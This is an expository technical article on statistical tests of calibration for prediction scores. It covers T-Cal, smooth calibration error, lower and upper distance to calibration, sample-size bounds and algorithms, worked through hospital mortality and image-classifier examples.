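The best number of bins depends on s, which an auditor rarely knows. The adaptive version of T-Cal runs the test with 2 bins, then 4, then 8 and so on, and rejects if any of these tests rejects. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, it divides 5% by the number of tests. For two classes and 10,000 cases there are 24 tests, each with a false alarm rate of about 0.2%.

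This raises the smallest detectable error by a factor of (log n)^(s/(4s+K−1)), or about 1.6 for 10,000 cases with s = 1 and K = 2. The number of samples needed rises by a factor of about √(log n), which is 3 at this size. Some increase of this kind is unavoidable in related testing problems, but Lee and colleagues do not show that theirs is the smallest possible.

They also give a second test with the same optimal rate. It splits the sample in half, keeps the real outcomes in one half and draws artificial ones from the predictions in the other. If the score is calibrated, the predictions attached to positive outcomes have the same distribution in both halves, and any good two-sample test can compare them. But splitting wastes data, and in simulations with 20,000 cases this test missed many more errors than T-Cal.

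### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues first tried T-Cal on artificial data with 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 cases. The predictions were uniform between 0 and 1, and the true rate alternated between above and below the prediction. They compared T-Cal with other tests, all with a false alarm rate of 5%. One compared the binned ECE, using a fixed number of bins, with its simulated distribution. Another, which goes back to David Cox in 1958, fitted a logistic curve from predictions to outcomes and checked whether its intercept was 0 and its slope 1.

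T-Cal missed far fewer errors than the other tests. More data did not help the others, because alternating errors cancel inside a bin of fixed width and barely affect a fitted slope. T-Cal narrows its bins as the sample grows. Correcting for chance and squaring the gaps instead of taking absolute values also improved its power. However, these data came from the family of errors for which Lee and colleagues designed the test, and T-Cal was given the value of s. If a hospital's score is too low for everyone, counting deaths uses the data more efficiently.

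They then applied the adaptive version to image classifiers from the 2010s. They tested whether the confidence in the top answer matched the accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 10,000 images to test the original networks. For the recalibrated versions, they used 2,000 images to adjust the confidences and 8,000 to test them. The table gives the ECE from 15 equal-width bins, followed by the test's verdict. "Accept" means only that the test did not reject.

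| Classifier | Not recalibrated | Platt scaling | Polynomial scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 121 | 2.02%, reject | 2.32%, reject | 1.71%, reject | 1.16%, reject | 0.97%, reject | 1.94%, reject |
| ResNet 50 | 2.23%, reject | 1.78%, reject | 1.29%, reject | 0.62%, reject | 1.12%, reject | 1.21%, reject |
| VGG-19 | 2.13%, reject | 1.71%, reject | 0.90%, accept | 1.13%, accept | 1.28%, reject | 1.67%, reject |

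After isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve, DenseNet and VGG-19 have almost the same ECE, but T-Cal rejects DenseNet and accepts VGG-19. It also rejects ResNet with an ECE of 0.62%, the lowest in the table. Lee and colleagues describe models with a smaller ECE as more likely to pass, but only two of the eighteen results are passes, so the table is weak evidence for that. The results in the last two columns come from separate binomial tests, because the methods in those columns produce only a few values, and are not directly comparable with the others.

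Sampling noise explains part of the disagreement. A perfectly calibrated classifier with an average confidence of 95% could have an average ECE of up to about 0.75% on 8,000 images with 15 bins, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point near that level are weak evidence about calibration. The number of bins matters too, because T-Cal can detect alternating errors that cancel out within each of 15 bins. On ImageNet, with 40,000 test images, T-Cal accepted one recalibrated DenseNet with an ECE of 0.62% and rejected another with 0.63%.

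### Newer uses

Studies of language models in 2026 still often report a calibration score without a test. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies a model's confidence before and after it reasons, uses the ECE with fixed bins and the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 frontier models, and reports that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but it also depends on how well the predictions separate right from wrong answers, so it does not by itself test calibration.

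The bound for few values applies directly to a model that states its confidence in whole percentages, because it uses at most 101 values. If these were all about equally common, detecting an ECE of 0.05 would take on the order of 4,000 questions, and estimating the accuracy at every stated confidence would take about 40,000. For a model that uses only multiples of ten, the same tasks would take about 1,300 and 4,400 questions.

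Kipnis works out the constants for a related problem, in which the model predicts a whole distribution for a continuous quantity, such as a patient's length of stay. We can record where each actual outcome falls in its predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1. If the model is calibrated, these numbers are uniform. For n outcomes, an error ε and a total risk R (the false alarm rate plus the rate of missed errors), the largest usable number of bins is

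N = n²ε⁴ / (8 [Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The error here is the total absolute difference between the actual density and the uniform one. In Kipnis's example there are 5,000 outcomes, and the density oscillates 50 times around the uniform one with an error of 0.127. For a total risk of 10%, the formula allows 303 bins. With 50 bins, every bin would cover exactly one full oscillation and the measured error would be 0, while thousands of bins would leave too few outcomes in each. The formula has the same √N/ε² form as the bound for t values, but its constants do not carry over to yes-or-no outcomes.

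An auditor can also create smoothness instead of assuming it. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) adds random noise of a fixed size to the predictions, which makes the noisy predictor's calibration curve extremely smooth. The auditor can then estimate a calibration error that covers both the mean and the variance of the predictions. The estimate is accurate to within about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise. However, this is the noisy predictor's error, and the noise can blur fast-changing errors in the original. The test in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* needs neither added noise nor a smooth error curve, because it targets the smooth calibration error instead of the ECE.

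## Which calibration error can be tested on any distribution?

An auditor who can neither round the score nor assume a smooth error curve can use a different error measure. On the order of 1/ε² patients are enough to test either the lower distance to calibration or the smooth calibration error on any distribution, however many values the score takes. By the coin-flip argument, no test can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

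### Distances in place of gaps

Błasiok and colleagues start from how much the predictions would have to change to become calibrated. For a predictor f, the distance to calibration is

dCE(f) = min E|f(x) − g(x)|,

where the minimum runs over all calibrated predictors g. Every such g sorts the inputs into groups and gives each group its average outcome, so the distance is the average change needed to reach the nearest of these groupings. For the earlier score of 0.501 for patients who will die and 0.499 for those who will survive, the nearest calibrated predictor is 0.5 for everyone, so the distance is only 0.001, although the ECE is 0.499.

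The possible groupings depend on the inputs, so an auditor who sees only predictions and outcomes cannot compute this distance exactly. The lower distance from the first section leaves the inputs out:

lower(D) = min E|u − v|,

where the minimum runs over all calibrated replacements u for the prediction v. Two patients with the same score may move to different values of u, even if nothing in their records would justify it. Błasiok and colleagues show that the result is the smallest distance to calibration among all populations that would produce the same pairs of prediction and outcome.

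*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the lower distance more visually. D can be pictured as sand on two parallel lines, one for each outcome, with the prediction as the position along the line. The work of moving sand is the amount moved times the distance it travels, and crossing from one line to the other counts as a distance of 1. The earth mover's distance between two piles is the least work needed to turn one into the other, and the lower distance is the least work needed to make the pile calibrated. Moving sand between the lines changes outcomes, but Gopalan and colleagues prove that allowing such changes never reduces the work needed.

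The smooth calibration error is

smCE(D) = max E[w(v)(y − v)],

where the maximum runs over weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and satisfy |w(a) − w(b)| ≤ |a − b|. It looks for the weighting that best exposes the errors, but the weights may change only gradually with the score. Without that condition, the best weights would be +1 wherever the true rate is above the score and −1 wherever it is below, and the result would be the ECE. With it, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth error of the score above is only about 0.0005.

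### Four patients by hand

Suppose four patients have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the first two die while the last two survive. Their residuals (outcome minus prediction) are 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8. No score repeats, so the unbinned ECE of this sample is the mean absolute residual, 0.7.

For the smooth error, neighbouring weights can differ by at most 0.2. The weights 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 give (0.24 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.24)/4 = 0.15. To see that no other weights do better, add up the residuals from the left, which gives running totals of 0.8, 1.4, 0.8 and 0. The weighted sum of the residuals then equals

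0.8(w₁ − w₂) + 1.4(w₂ − w₃) + 0.8(w₃ − w₄).

Each difference is at most 0.2, so the sum is at most 0.6 and the average at most 0.15.

For the lower distance, we can move all four scores to 0.5, which is the death rate. The shifts are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so the lower distance is at most 0.2. To see that it is exactly 0.2, suppose we move some patients to a value u below 0.5 instead. Compared with a move to 0.5, this shortens the shift for each patient who died by at most 0.5 − u and lengthens it for each survivor by 0.5 − u. If u is calibrated, the patients there include more survivors than deaths, so the total shift cannot decrease. The same argument works above 0.5 with the roles reversed.

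This score ranks the patients in exactly the wrong order, but its distance from calibration is only 0.2. Both measures describe how far the scores are from calibrated probabilities, and a score of 0.5 for every patient would be calibrated here.

### How the measures relate

In the example the smooth error is three-quarters of the lower distance. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the ratio is always between 1/2 and 2:

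½ · lower(D) ≤ smCE(D) ≤ 2 · lower(D).

The upper bound is easier to prove. Suppose that moving each prediction v to u makes the predictions calibrated. Then E[w(u)(y − u)] = 0 for every weight function w. Replacing u with v changes the weight and the residual by at most |u − v| each. Both are at most 1 in absolute value, so the expectation changes by at most 2E|u − v|.

Błasiok and colleagues prove the lower bound with linear programming duality, and Gopalan and colleagues give a shorter proof. They compare the real pairs (v, y) with simulated pairs in which y is 1 with probability v. The simulated pairs are calibrated, so the lower distance is at most the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. By a classical theorem (Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality), that distance is the largest gap between the real and simulated averages of any function h(v, y) that changes no faster than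 its arguments move. The gap equals

E[(h(v, 1) − h(v, 0))(y − v)].

The difference h(v, 1) − h(v, 0) stays between −1 and 1 and changes at most twice as fast as v. Half of it is therefore a permitted weight function, so the gap is at most twice the smooth error.

Gopalan and Hu proved that the ECE is the total variation distance between the same real and simulated pairs. Predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 are simply different under total variation but only 0.002 apart under the earth mover's distance, so the smooth error, unlike the ECE, barely changes when the predictions barely change.

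Błasiok and colleagues call a calibration measure μ consistent if there are positive constants a, b, c and s such that

b · dCE(f)ˢ ≤ μ(f) ≤ a · dCE(f)ᶜ

for every predictor and every population. The upper bound means that a nearly calibrated score always has a small error, and the lower bound means that a score far from calibrated never does. The ECE breaks the upper bound, as the scores of 0.499 and 0.501 show. Binned ECE breaks the lower bound because errors can cancel within a bin. The Brier score breaks the upper bound too: a prediction of 0.5 for a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25.

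The smooth error is consistent, since it always lies between dCE²/32 and 2 · dCE, where dCE is the distance from calibration. A score at distance 0.1 therefore has a smooth error between about 0.0003 and 0.2. The range is wide because no measure that uses only predictions and outcomes, without the inputs, can avoid the squared term in the lower bound.

### Why about 1/ε² samples are enough

The running totals from the four-patient example also show why the smooth error is easy to estimate. For a sample of n patients, let R(t) be the sum of the residuals of everyone with a score of at most t. Because w changes at a rate of at most 1,

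| Σᵢ w(vᵢ)(yᵢ − vᵢ) | ≤ |R(1)| + ∫₀¹ |R(t)| dt

for every permitted w at once. If the score is calibrated, each R(t) averages 0 with a standard deviation of at most √n/2, since the outcome of a patient with score v has variance v(1 − v) ≤ 1/4. Dividing by n, we find that the smooth error of the sample has a root-mean-square size of at most 1/√n. By Chebyshev's inequality, it exceeds √3/√n with probability at most 1/3.

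Suppose the lower distance is at least ε. The smooth error is then at least ε/2, so some weight function w has an expected value of at least ε/2. The sample average for this w has a standard deviation of at most 1/√n, so with probability at least 2/3 it is at least ε/2 − √3/√n. The sample's smooth error is at least this average. With n = 48/ε² patients, √3/√n equals ε/4, so a tester that outputs "yes" when the sample's smooth error is at most ε/4 meets both conditions. Hu and colleagues use this threshold in their theorem for the plain test.

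For ε = 0.05, the formula gives 19,200 patients, while the two-point lower bound is 45. The constants in this argument are loose, and an auditor could reduce the number of patients needed by simulating outcomes from the predictions to set the threshold, as Lee and colleagues recommend for T-Cal. More importantly, the formula does not depend on the number of different scores or the shape of the error curve.

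Błasiok and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distribution, calibrated or not, O(log(1/δ)/ε²) samples are enough to estimate the smooth calibration error to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Their proof uses the Rademacher complexity of the weight functions, which measures how well a family of functions can match random signs attached to the sample. If no score repeats, functions that may jump can match any signs, which is why the ECE of a sample need not approach the true ECE as the sample grows. When the functions must change gradually, their average correlation with the signs is at most on the order of 1/√n for n samples.

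The lower distance also takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. A random sample of n pairs is typically within about 1/√n of the population in earth mover's distance, up to a constant. The lower distance is the earth mover's distance to the fixed set of calibrated distributions, so its values for the sample and the population differ by at most the distance between the two.

A third measure with this sample requirement is the Laplace kernel calibration error. For a sample with residuals rᵢ, it is the square root of

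(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ rⱼ exp(−|vᵢ − vⱼ|).

This resembles the sum over pairs of patients with the same score, but it includes every pair and gives less weight to pairs with distant scores. For the four patients it is about 0.25. Błasiok and colleagues prove that it is consistent and that the choice of kernel matters. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(vᵢ − vⱼ)²), some clearly miscalibrated distributions have an exponentially small error. To save time, they suggest averaging 10n randomly chosen terms of the double sum, but this estimates the square of the error. When the error is near zero, estimating its square to within 0.01 leaves an uncertainty of up to 0.1 in the error itself.

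### Computing the smooth error quickly

The definition of the smooth error involves infinitely many weight functions, but only the weights at the n observed scores affect the result. Write xᵢ for the weight of patient i. The smooth error of the sample is the solution of a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ(yᵢ − vᵢ), with |xᵢ| ≤ 1 and |xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ |vᵢ − vⱼ| for every pair i, j.

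Joining the solution's weights with straight lines gives a permitted weight function. A million patients form about 500 billion pairs, and for n patients, general-purpose solvers take at least n² steps even under the most optimistic assumptions about matrix multiplication. Hu and colleagues reduce the time to O(n log² n).

The first step is to sort the patients by score and keep only the constraints between neighbours. If the weights of neighbouring patients differ by no more than their scores do, the same holds for any two patients, because the differences between neighbours add up. This leaves n − 1 constraints for n patients.

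They then take the dual of the program, which is a minimum-cost flow problem. Patient i starts with an amount (yᵢ − vᵢ)/n, positive or negative, and the task is to cancel all the amounts by moving them through a network at the lowest total cost. The network connects each patient to the next, at a cost per unit equal to the difference between their scores, and connects every patient to one extra point, the hub, at a cost of 1 per unit. The lowest total cost equals the smooth error.

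For the four patients, the amounts are 0.2, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.2. The three links of the path carry 0.2, 0.35 and 0.2 units over a distance of 0.2 each, which again gives 0.15. The hub matters when the amounts do not add up to zero. In the hospital example from the first section, 30% of patients have a score of 0.3 that is 0.1 too low, and 10% have a score of 0.7 that is 0.1 too high. The amounts are therefore 0.03 at 0.3 and −0.01 at 0.7. Cancelling 0.01 over a distance of 0.4 adds 0.004 to the error, and sending the other 0.02 to the hub adds 0.02. The smooth error is 0.024, compared with an ECE of 0.04.

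The last step solves the flow problem by dynamic programming, which builds the solution one patient at a time. Once we know the flow on each link of the path, the flows to the hub follow, because each patient must end with nothing left over. Let Aᵢ(z) be the lowest cost of dealing with the first i patients if z units pass along the link to patient i + 1. Each Aᵢ is a convex function made of at most i + 2 straight pieces (a few more at the last link), so the algorithm only has to store where the pieces meet and how steep they are. For each new patient it makes three changes:

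- it shifts the function sideways by the patient's amount;
- it cuts every slope to between −1 and 1, because the hub can take or supply an extra unit at a cost of 1;
- it adds the cost of the next link, which makes the slopes lower to the left of zero and higher to the right.

Changing the slopes one by one would again take on the order of n² steps in total. Hu and colleagues instead store them in a segment tree, a data structure that can update a whole range of entries in O(log n) steps. A binary search finds where to cut the slopes. It makes O(log n) lookups of O(log n) steps each, so each patient takes O(log² n) steps. For a million patients, n log² n is about 400 million.

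They timed the algorithm on synthetic data, averaging over 10 runs. The table gives seconds.

| Solver | 1,024 cases | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General linear programming (CVXPY) | 0.105 | 1.58 | 45.7 | 245 |
| Commercial flow solver (Gurobi) | 0.063 | 0.238 | 1.45 | 3.19 |
| New algorithm, plain Python | 0.177 | 0.899 | 4.66 | 10.6 |
| New algorithm, with the faster PyPy | 0.079 | 0.176 | 0.621 | 2.05 |

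All four solvers gave the same answers to within a billionth. At the largest size, the new algorithm was about 120 times as fast as the general solver. Most of that gain comes from recasting the problem as a flow, since the commercial flow solver was 77 times as fast as the general solver.

### Accepting small errors

A tolerant tester must accept when the lower distance is at most ε₂, which means the smooth error is at most 2ε₂. It must reject when the lower distance is at least ε₁, which means the smooth error is at least ε₁/2. A threshold on the smooth error can separate the two cases only if ε₁/2 is larger than 2ε₂, so Hu and colleagues require ε₁ > 4ε₂. The number of samples is then on the order of 1/(ε₁ − 4ε₂)². For example, an auditor could accept scores whose lower distance is at most 0.01 and reject those whose lower distance is at least 0.05. The guarantee does not cover accepting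 at 0.04 and rejecting at 0.05, because the smooth error could be as high as 0.08 in the first case and as low as 0.025 in the second.

A better proof might reduce the factor of 4, but not below 2. The four patients, taken as a whole population, have a smooth error of 0.15 and a lower distance of 0.2. Suppose that in a second population, half the patients have a score of 0.3 and die, and the other half have a score of 0.5 and survive. The smooth error is again 0.15, from weights of 1 and 0.8, but the lower distance is only 0.1. Raising 0.3 to 0.5 makes the score calibrated, and no smaller change would do, since the average score must rise from 0.4 to the death rate of 0.5. Even with unlimited data, a test based on the smooth error alone could not accept at a lower distance of 0.1 and reject at 0.2. Hu and colleagues use populations like the second one to prove that the factor must be at least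 3/2, and this pair raises that bound to 2.

They remove the factor by approximating the lower distance of the sample directly, which is also a linear program. Its unknowns are how much of each score-outcome pair moves to each new value u, and it minimises the total movement. The constraints account for every patient and make the new values calibrated, which means that among the cases at u, the positive outcomes times 1 − u must equal the negative outcomes times u. Restricting u to a grid with spacing η/2 raises the answer by at most η, so about 2/η values are enough.

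This program is larger than the one for the smooth error, and Hu and colleagues did not find a similar way to solve it. They replace the constraints with a penalty for violating them, which allows a faster approximate solver. A repair step then makes the result valid. It first restores the correct amount for each patient. Then, if there are too many survivors at some u, it moves the surplus to 0, where survivors are always calibrated, and if there are too many deaths, it moves the surplus to 1. They prove that the repair adds no more to the objective than the penalty it removes, so breaking the constraints cannot improve the best value of the penalized objective.

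This tolerant tester works for any ε₁ > ε₂ and needs on the order of 1/(ε₁ − ε₂)² samples, which matches the coin bound. It runs in O(n log n/(ε₁ − ε₂)²) time, or O(n² log n) when the gap is as small as n samples allow. General-purpose solvers would take at least n^2.5 steps. For a million patients, n² log n is roughly 50,000 times the n log² n needed for the smooth error, so an auditor who can accept the factor of 4 has good reason to use the smooth error.

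Tolerance therefore increases the number of samples needed much less here than in distribution testing. For the lower distance, plain testing at ε, tolerant testing with a gap of ε, and estimation to within ε all need on the order of 1/ε² samples.

### Two measures that take more samples

Not every consistent measure is this easy to test. The surrogate interval calibration error of Błasiok and colleagues corrects the binned ECE. It divides the range of scores into bins of equal width, shifts the boundaries by a random amount, averages the binned error over the shifts and adds the bin width. It then takes the smallest result over the widths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Adding the width penalises wide bins, in which errors can cancel. The convolved ECE adds random Gaussian noise to each prediction, reflecting values outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it, and measures the average residual at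 each noisy value. The noise level is chosen to equal the resulting error.

Hu and colleagues prove that a plain test of the interval error needs at least on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples. They reuse the t scores with errors of random sign and set the error α to 1/(3t), which is also the gap between neighbouring scores. Bins narrower than this gap separate all the scores, which gives an error of 1/(3t), and wider bins add at least 1/(3t) for their width, so the interval error is at least 1/(3t) whatever the signs are. With ε = 1/(3t), the earlier bound of about 0.18 √t/α² becomes about 0.1 ε^(−2.5).

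The convolved ECE behaves similarly. Noise much smaller than the gap does not mix neighbouring scores, and larger noise already counts as a large error. Gaussian noise occasionally crosses the gap, so the bound is weaker by a factor of (ln(1/ε))^(1/4) and has a much smaller constant.

A tester for the lower distance need not reject these populations. Errors with random signs mostly cancel between neighbours, so the lower distance is typically on the order of α/√t. For t = 33 and α = 0.01, this is about 0.002.

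| Measure | Range, if the lower distance is d | Order of samples for a plain test |
|---|---|---|
| Lower distance | d | ε^(−2) |
| Smooth calibration error | d/2 to 2d | ε^(−2) |
| Surrogate interval error | d to 6√d | at least ε^(−2.5) |
| Convolved ECE | d/2 to 2√d | at least ε^(−2.5), up to logarithms |

At ε = 0.01, the lower bound for the interval error is about 10,000 patients, compared with a lower bound of 1,111 from the coin argument. The number guaranteed to be enough for the smooth error is 48/ε², or 480,000. The theorems show that the interval error becomes harder to test as ε shrinks, but not which test needs fewer patients at an accuracy a hospital would choose. The known estimator for the interval error uses on the order of ε^(−3) samples, so these results show only that the exponent of 1/ε is between 2.5 and 3.

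Hu and colleagues also compared the measures on synthetic data. The predictions were uniform between 0 and 0.99, and the true rate was always 0.01 higher, so the lower distance was 0.01. For ε values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1, they ran a test that accepted if the measured error was at most ε/2. The table gives the smallest ε at which the test accepted in most of 100 runs. Hu and colleagues regard a value closer to 0.01 as more reliable.

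| Measure | 65 cases | 129 | 257 | 513 | 1,025 | 2,049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lower distance | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Convolved ECE | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The lower distance has no entries for larger samples because its general solver became unstable. Some of the other entries do not fit the set-up as described. A sample's lower distance and smooth error are both at least as large as the gap between its average outcome and its average prediction. With 129 cases, chance alone would keep that gap above 0.005 in about eight runs out of nine, so most runs should not pass at ε = 0.01. With 2,049 cases, at most about a quarter should pass. The smooth error plausibly ranks ahead of the convolved ECE, but the absolute values are weak evidence about how many cases an auditor needs.

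Their other experiment used a DenseNet image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They drew 256 random test examples at a time and took the median smooth error over 20 draws. It was 0.227 for the original network, 0.215 after isotonic regression and 0.154 after temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted constant before converting them to probabilities. An earlier study that used binned ECE had also found temperature scaling the most effective. On 256 examples, the smooth error of a calibrated predictor averages at most 1/√256, or about 0.06, so all three versions were clearly miscalibrated. The corrections may have fallen short because Hu and colleagues fitted both on the training images, where a network is usually more accurate than on new ones.

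## Can an auditor measure the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor?

The lower distance to calibration is easy to test, but it can be much smaller than the distance to calibration. It allows patients with identical records to receive different new scores, which no real predictor can do. A hospital that wants to know how much its score would have to change to become calibrated needs the distance to calibration, which is much harder to measure.

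### Why the exact distance is harder

How a calibrated predictor groups the inputs determines its values. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a population with finitely many inputs therefore has finitely many calibrated predictors, at most one for each partition of the inputs. The number of partitions grows quickly, from 15 for four inputs to about 52 trillion for twenty.

The set of calibrated predictors is not convex. Suppose half of the patients share a record that makes death certain and the other half share one that makes survival certain. Only two predictors of death are calibrated. One assigns 0.5 to everyone, and the other assigns 1 to the first half and 0 to the second. Their average assigns 0.75 and 0.25, and it is not calibrated because everyone with a score of 0.75 dies. Linear programming works on convex sets, so it cannot search this one directly.

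The lower distance makes the problem convex by letting us give different scores to patients with the same record. Qiao illustrates the effect with four equally common kinds of patient. Two kinds have a score of 0.45 and two have a score of 0.55. At each score, one kind is certain to die and the other is certain to survive. The nearest calibrated predictor gives everyone 0.5, so the distance is 0.05. If patients of the same kind can get different scores, we can move a tenth of the dying patients at 0.45 up to 0.55 and a tenth of the survivors at 0.55 down to 0.45. The death rates at the two scores then become 0.45 and 0.55. Only 5% of all patients move, each by 0.1, so the lower distance is at most 0.005.

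### Predictions and outcomes do not determine the distance

If the patients' records gain an entry that marks exactly those two tenths, a predictor can use the mark to make the same exchange, so the distance to calibration falls from 0.05 to at most 0.005. The mark doesn't change any patient's score or outcome. An auditor with prediction-only access therefore receives the same data with or without it, and no number of pairs is enough to tell the two distances apart.

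Błasiok and colleagues proved this with a similar pair of four-input populations. With scores of 1/2 ± ε in place of 0.45 and 0.55, the two distances are ε and at most 2ε². They also proved that the gap is never worse than quadratic. If the lower distance is d, the distance to calibration is at most 4√d. This bound is 0.04 when d is 0.0001 but rises to 0.4 when d is 0.01.

### The upper distance

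The upper distance to calibration is the smallest average change that makes the score calibrated when all patients with the same score must get the same new score. In the example, the death rate is 1/2 at both scores, so the only calibrated choice is 0.5 for everyone and the upper distance is 0.05, with or without the mark. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the upper distance is the largest distance to calibration among all populations that would produce the same pairs, just as the lower distance is the smallest.

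The upper distance is at most the binned ECE plus the bin width, because replacing a score with the death rate in its bin moves the score by at most the bin width plus the gap between the bin's average score and its death rate. With 20 equal bins and a binned ECE of 0.02, the score is within 0.07 of a calibrated one. An auditor can establish this from pairs of scores and outcomes alone, and sampling noise usually makes the bound too cautious by inflating the binned ECE.

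Estimating the upper distance precisely takes many more samples. Gopalan and colleagues prove that telling an upper distance on the order of ε from one on the order of ε² takes at least on the order of √N samples, where N is the number of values that the score takes. This is hard for the same reason as estimating the ECE: scores rarely repeat. Suppose half of the N values are extremely close to 0.45 and the other half extremely close to 0.55. In one case, the death rate is 1/2 at every value, so the upper distance is 0.05. In the other, a fair coin has fixed a single outcome for each value. Swapping a tenth of the fatal values near 0.45 with a tenth of the harmless ones near 0.55 then brings the death rates in the two groups to about 0.45 and 0.55, so the upper distance is only about 0.005.

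The two worlds produce the same data until a score repeats. With a million possible scores, an auditor needs at least about 800 patients to tell the worlds apart, and with a continuous score no finite sample is enough. The distance to calibration is even harder to estimate from pairs, because in the example of the marked records no sample size suffices even though the score takes only two values.

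### Computing the distance with full knowledge

Seeing the inputs removes this ambiguity, but the auditor must still compute the distance. Suppose the auditor knows the whole population: every possible input, how common it is, and its death rate. Qiao gives an exact algorithm for populations that are uniform (all inputs are equally common) and noiseless (each input determines the outcome). It takes on the order of |X|⁴ steps, where |X| is the number of inputs.

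In that case, all the inputs that lead to death are interchangeable, and so are all those that lead to survival. When interchangeable points move along a line, the total distance they move is smallest if they stay in order. So each group in the best partition consists of a consecutive run of deaths and a consecutive run of survivors, and the algorithm can build the partition from the lowest scores upwards.

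If either assumption fails, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. A small example shows why. Of every 48 patients, 24 have a score of 0.5, and 14 of them die. The other 24 have a score of 0.6, and 12 of them die. Moving 4 survivors from 0.6 to 0.5 makes both scores right, with 14 deaths among the 28 patients at 0.5 and 12 among the 20 at 0.6. The average change is 0.4/48, or about 0.008. No calibrated predictor is closer, because the average score must fall by that much to match the overall death rate.

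But the predictor must move everyone with the same record together. Suppose the 12 survivors at 0.6 have three kinds of record, and all other patients with the same score and outcome share one record. If the three kinds contain 1, 3 and 8 patients, the first two add up to the required 4. If they contain 2, 3 and 7, no combination adds up to 4, and the distance rises to about 0.027. Finding the nearest calibrated predictor thus means solving the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Qiao uses populations of this form to prove hardness when the inputs are noiseless but not equally common. When the inputs are equally common but noisy, the proof is longer, and the numbers are encoded in the death rates instead.

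The distance is easier to approximate. We can divide the range of scores into about 1/ε intervals and, for any calibrated predictor, merge the groups whose values lie in the same interval. The merged predictor is still calibrated, and no value has moved by more than ε. We therefore only need to consider predictors with about 1/ε values and track the number of deaths and survivors at each value.

Qiao's algorithm does this in (|X|/ε)^O(1/ε) steps, which is polynomial in |X| for any fixed ε. But for a million inputs and ε = 0.05, even an exponent of exactly 1/ε would mean about 10¹⁴⁶ steps. It is an open question whether the running time can be polynomial in both |X| and 1/ε.

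### Whole patients and fractions of patients

If no record repeats in a sample, each patient counts once and has one known outcome, so the sample is uniform and noiseless. The |X|⁴ algorithm can therefore compute the exact distance on the sample, but for a million patients it would take about 10²⁴ steps.

For large samples this is rarely necessary, because an auditor can instead compute the lower distance, which allows fractions of a patient to be moved, and know how far off the answer could be. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance*, show that for such a sample of T patients, the exact distance exceeds the lower distance by at most 41 T^(1/3) in total. With a million patients, the average difference is at most 0.0041. If the score takes only m values, the total difference is also at most m. For scores in whole percentages, which take 101 values, the average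 difference among a million patients is then at most about 0.0001.

The two distances differ because a group of whole patients can match only certain death rates. Two patients can have a rate of exactly 1/2, but a rate of exactly 0.49 requires at least a hundred. To bound the difference, Wang and Yang round the new scores to an uneven grid of fractions, then assign whole patients to each fraction in packets the size of its denominator. A parameter H sets how fine the grid is. The rounding adds at most T/H² in total and the packets add at most 20H, so setting H near T^(1/3) balances the two.

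The exponent of T cannot be lower, because they also construct samples in which the difference is at least T^(1/3)/1000. These samples consist of many small clusters of scores, like the pair 0.45 and 0.55, in which the best exchange would move less than one patient in each direction.

This result also implies that the distance measured on a sample can be far too small. Suppose every patient has a different record, but the records carry no information about who will die, so the true risk is 1/2 for everyone. If half of the patients have a score of 0.45 and half have 0.55, the only calibrated predictor assigns 0.5 to everyone, and the distance is 0.05. In a sample of a million patients, however, every record appears to determine the outcome. The sample's lower distance is at most about 0.005, and because there are only two scores, its exact distance is at most 0.000002 higher. The measured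 distance is therefore at most about a tenth of the true one. The calibrated predictor that achieves it is overfitted, because it selects patients by outcomes that their records could not have predicted.

### What a sample with records can show

Overestimating the distance is less of a problem. Qiao proves that on the order of 1/ε³ samples are enough to ensure, with probability 99%, that the sample's distance exceeds the true distance by at most ε. This sample size does not depend on |X|.

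The proof starts with the calibrated predictor nearest to the score on the whole population and merges its groups until it has at most k values, which adds at most 1/k to the distance. The average change from the score to this merged predictor on a sample of n patients has an expected value equal to the population average. The merged predictor is no longer exactly calibrated on the sample, but correcting its k values adds at most ½√(k/n) on average. The expected overestimate is at most 1/k + ½√(k/n). With 13,500 patients and k = 60, this bound is 1/60 + 1/30 = 0.05.

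A large measured distance is therefore evidence of a large true distance. Suppose an auditor has enough patients for ε = 0.05 and measures a distance of 0.12. The auditor can then say with 99% confidence that every calibrated predictor differs from the hospital's score by at least 0.07 on average. A measured distance of 0.01 would not show that the score is close to a calibrated predictor, because the true distance could be much larger.

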